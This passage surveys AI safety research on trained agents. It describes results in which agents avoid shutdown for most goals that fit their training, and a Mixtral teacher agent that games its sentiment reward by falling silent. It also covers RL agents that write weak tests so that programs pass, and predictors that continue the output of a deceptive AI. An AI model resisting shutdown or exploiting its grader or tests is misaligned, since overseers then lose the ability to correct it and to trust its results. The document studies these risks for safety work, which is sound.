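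Later work relaxed the requirement of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the argument applies to many other ways of making decisions, if changing their parameters can redirect them from one outcome to others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that such results are more informative about agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. For most goals, gaining only a little power might not be worth the effort.

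### Extending the result to trained agents

Training selects among goals, so it might remove the tendency that the theorems describe. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines this by considering every goal that fits an agent's training, meaning every reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents earned reward in training for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit the training. When researchers moved the coin, an agent ignored it and ran to the end.

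Now suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of the new states does not affect training, so every rearranged goal still fits. Let $s$ be a new state that the agent can keep revisiting, and let $V$ be the expected number of visits after discounting. If $V$ is above 1 and the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal, then:

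$$r_{\text{shutdown}} \ge V r_s > r_s$$

Swapping the two rewards reverses the choice, because revisiting $s$ is then worth $V r_{\text{shutdown}}$ and shutting down is worth $r_s$. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts, one for each state's swap, that favour avoiding it. Therefore, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when $n = 9$.

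Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it at random from those that fit. Real training probably does not work this way, since networks tend to carry over patterns from familiar situations to similar new ones. If developers included shutdown in training, the swap would change the training rewards and the proof would not cover that case. The result is a good reason to worry about situations that training never covered, but the 90% figure does not estimate how often a real model would resist shutdown.

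Training might also strengthen a dangerous goal that a model already has. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if a model behaved well only to avoid penalties, the high reward it earned would reinforce the misaligned goal behind that behaviour.

### Being close to an imitator is not being close to the person

A KL penalty keeps a model trained to maximise reward close to a predictor of people who would never do anything terrible. This appears to combine the benefits of both methods, but *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows why it may fail.

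Their simplest example is a coin, where heads stands for a dangerous action that a trusted person never takes. An imitator that has seen only a limited amount of the person's behaviour gives heads a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is then only 0.005, and a policy that copies the imitator has a divergence of zero from it. Yet the divergence from the policy to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the person never would. RL can also amplify the error, since a policy that chooses heads every time has a divergence of only $\log 200$, about 5.3, from the imitator. Likelihood training keeps the divergence from the person to the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the policy to the imitator small, but together they do not keep the policy close to the person.

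The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, $\xi$, that considers every computable model of the trusted person's behaviour. It gives each model a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program for that model, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The theorem shows that whenever something simple happens for the first time, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator, even if the trusted person would never act that way. With logarithms to base 2, the bound is:

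$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the utility function that the agent maximises, $E$ is the unprecedented event, and $v$ is the level of utility that the policy exceeds, which can be anything below the maximum. $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. We can call the whole right-hand side $\Delta$. The proof has five steps:

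1. A short program can search for a policy that achieves more than $v$. It does not need to list the policy's actions.
2. For every model of the person, there is an altered copy that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then follows the policy from the search.
3. The copy's program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
4. Since $E$ has never happened, the original and the copy have made the same predictions, and no evidence has favoured one over the other.
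5. After $E$, the imitator therefore gives the high-reward policy a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$, so following that policy costs at most $\Delta$ bits of divergence.

If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, for example, the agent could pursue high reward for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of about 69 nats. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would reach that total in about 7,000 tokens.

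More training data helps very little, because it rules out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets. They do not suggest replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in probability between two policies. Under a limit on that distance, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the imitator is perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

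### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral. The base model played a student and an RL agent played the teacher. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a small sentiment model scored it. The agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation, measured from the same base model.

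With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. It used much of its budget at the start, and once both sides had fallen silent, continuing the pattern used almost none. With a budget of 10, the agent changed in similar ways but could not keep the student silent throughout. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching above that of the budget-10 agents 84.7% of the time and above that of the budget-20 agents 88.7% of the time.

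A budget of 10 is enough to make behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep answering a student with silence in even one conversation in 22,000, so they infer that the agent had moved further from real teachers than from the model of them.

The theorem is a much stronger claim than this experiment can support. It concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run and that Mixtral only loosely resembles. It also shows only that a dangerous policy exists, and RL would still have to find it. In the experiment, silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the result did not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. The failure was partly due to the grader, which gave half marks for an empty reply, and nobody could compare the result with a penalty based on real teachers. The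 researchers also did only a few runs, and they discarded one of the four with a budget of 10 because the agent had earned too little reward. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can give simple, unhelpful behaviour enough probability for RL to exploit it under a fairly tight limit.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that underestimates the probability of any action it is unsure about. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed it for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

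| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Ordinary average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action X | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Safe action Y | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Dangerous action | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the person | not available | not available | not available | 10% |

An agent that always takes the dangerous action has a KL divergence of $\log 20$, about 3.0, from the ordinary average, but an infinite divergence from the cautious imitator. In general, if the true model of the person is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is within a given limit is therefore within the same limit of the person. A parameter controls how many models the set includes, and setting it low enough makes it very likely that the true model always stays in the set.

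The imitator also asks for help less often as it learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, even over an unlimited future. They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent's choices. Over 32,768 time steps, about three eighths of which required a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left.

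Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several networks and using the lowest of their probabilities might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks could all make the same mistake. The imitator might also require human help too often to be useful, and staying close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people. The guarantee also makes the system only about as safe as the person it imitates. Pretraining text comes from millions of people, many of whom wrote things that no developer would want a model to act on.

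### Harm from prediction, and restraint from reward

Given a harmful text, an accurate predictor will write a harmful continuation. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about prompts that lead a model to predict the output of a malicious AI without the user realising it. For example, a model asked for a brilliant research paper from the future may predict what a future AI would write, and that AI might be deceptive. More careful prompts can reduce this risk, but a prompt can only specify what the model would observe. Specifying that a paper appears on a respected website, for instance, doesn't guarantee that a trustworthy person wrote it.

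A predictor also becomes part of a maximiser when someone uses it to choose actions. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that predicts the camera images each action would lead to, then picks the action whose images show the happiest people. It could choose an action that only makes people look happy on camera. This can happen even if the predictor is entirely accurate, because the fault comes from searching for the best-looking prediction.

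Reward training can reduce some of these risks by teaching a model to refuse. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning as safety training for models that reason before answering. Both methods used prompts from the STAR-1 safety data set. Supervised fine-tuning also used the data set's written answers, while RL used a reward model and a KL penalty. In the table, AttaQ is a score from 0 to 1 for how harmless the model's answers to hostile questions were, and AIR-Bench is the share of risky requests that the model refused.

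| Model | Safety training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none added | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| | supervised | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| | RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | none added | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| | supervised | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| | RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

RL gave the best result in every column, but supervised fine-tuning achieved about 60% to 95% of RL's safety gains. Likelihood training can therefore also teach refusal if its examples are good. Poor examples can make a model less safe. For instance, training on another safety data set lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. DeepSeek also made the first model in the table by imitation, training a smaller model on R1's answers. That model scored 0.35 on AttaQ's questions about deception, while an ordinary assistant of the same size scored 0.91.

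These tests covered models with up to 8 billion parameters and did not include targeted attacks. AIR-Bench counts refusals, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The tests also did not measure whether the models' factual statements were honest. Reward can teach honesty if the grader can recognise false statements, but a grader that misses them will reward the convincing ones.

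A predictor and a reward maximiser are also less distinct than they sound. With a KL penalty, the target of RL is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this target as the base policy with an exponential tilt. Hubinger and colleagues count this kind of RL as another way of conditioning a predictor, although they are unsure whether the resulting models are best understood as predictors. But conditioning on a high score is safe only if high scores usually come from good behaviour, and the top score in the four-answer example did not.

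### Strength, episode length and the grader

If prediction and reward differ only in degree, the strength of optimisation measures part of the difference. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target can make no output more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference model. That limit is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, and too large to offer any protection at $\beta = 0.01$. A harmful output with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model would stay below about one in 45,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. In the teaching experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the agents with the smaller budget to those with the larger one 82.3% of the time. But strong optimisation is not harmful in itself, as the four-answer example showed once the grader was corrected.

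The length of the rewarded episode matters because power is useful only later. If $\gamma = 0$, only the next state's reward counts, and an agent gains nothing from keeping options open. Krakovna and Kramar's proof also requires a future long enough for repeated visits to be worth more than a single one. The teaching experiment gives a different kind of evidence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total KL budget, silence became more common for the agents with a budget of 20 and stayed about as common for those with 10. The agent used some of its KL budget once to change the pattern and benefited for longer, so behaviour can change a lot even when the divergence per token is low.

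Even accuracy can become a dangerous goal if a model can influence what it will have to predict. Suppose a forecaster earns reward for accuracy over a year, and people act on its forecasts. It could score well by choosing forecasts that make events more predictable. A model trained on a fixed archive cannot do this during training.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of episode length more directly in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary RL, an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Under MONA, each step earns only its own reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be. The overseer supplies the foresight, and a step earns nothing extra if it later makes cheating easier. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary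 RL encouraged weak tests that the program could easily pass, and MONA prevented this. In the two other settings, MONA also prevented multi-step exploits that the overseer could not detect.

This is good evidence that long-range credit is a separate source of risk, since MONA used no information that ordinary RL lacked. The settings were small, though, and two of the three had only two steps. MONA does not stop a model from exploiting the grader in a single step, for example through flattery. It also gives up good plans whose early steps the overseer cannot recognise as useful, which may reduce performance.

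A weak grader causes trouble under either kind of training. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels, using supervised fine-tuning in some cases and RL in others. They proved a bound on the strong model's average squared error in judging answers:

$$\text{error}_{\text{strong}} \le \left(\sqrt{\text{error}_{\text{weak}}} + \sqrt{\text{disagreement}}\right)^2$$

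The disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' judgements. If the weak model's error is 0.04 and the disagreement is 0.01, the strong model's error is at most 0.09, so it could be better or worse than the weak model. The researchers also counted how many of the strong model's errors were made confidently on questions where the weak model was unsure. They call these errors deception, although the measure does not require intent. Such errors were most closely associated with how widely the strong model's confidence varied. Replacing reward with imitation does not remove this problem if the examples come from a source that cannot tell good answers from bad.

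The three conditions can also reinforce one another. A flaw in the grader does little damage under weak optimisation, and a long episode gives an agent more ways to exploit it. RL on long tasks with an automatic grader and a small or absent penalty combines all three. Likelihood training on a fixed archive avoids the first two, but the model still learns whatever the archive contains.

| Type of training | How harm could arise | What would limit it | Evidence |
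|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a broad body of text | The model imitates harmful people or AI systems, or continues a harmful prompt | Careful prompts and choice of data | Mostly argument about future models |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers | The model copies faults in the examples | Better examples | In Jia and colleagues' tests, AttaQ changed by between −0.24 and +0.39 |
| RL on single answers, strong KL penalty | The model keeps the reference model's faults and may amplify some of them | A safe reference model and a limit on total divergence | Exact formula for the target, which training may miss |
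| RL on single answers, weak or no penalty | The model exploits the grader's errors | An accurate grader, or stopping early | Repeated experiments on overoptimisation |
| RL on long tasks | Early steps prepare later exploits, and access or survival becomes useful | Secure test environments and shorter credit | Experiments with agents, plus theorems about idealised ones |
| Rewarding each step by an overseer's foresight (MONA) | The model exploits the overseer's errors within one step | A far-sighted overseer | Three small settings |
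| RL close to an imitator that asks for help | The model repeats harm that the trusted person might do | A trustworthy person who is available to answer | Proofs, and a toy test of the imitator alone |
| Scientist AI | Goals emerge unintentionally, or people act on mistaken estimates of harm | Training isolated from the world, and questions about imagined worlds | A research plan |
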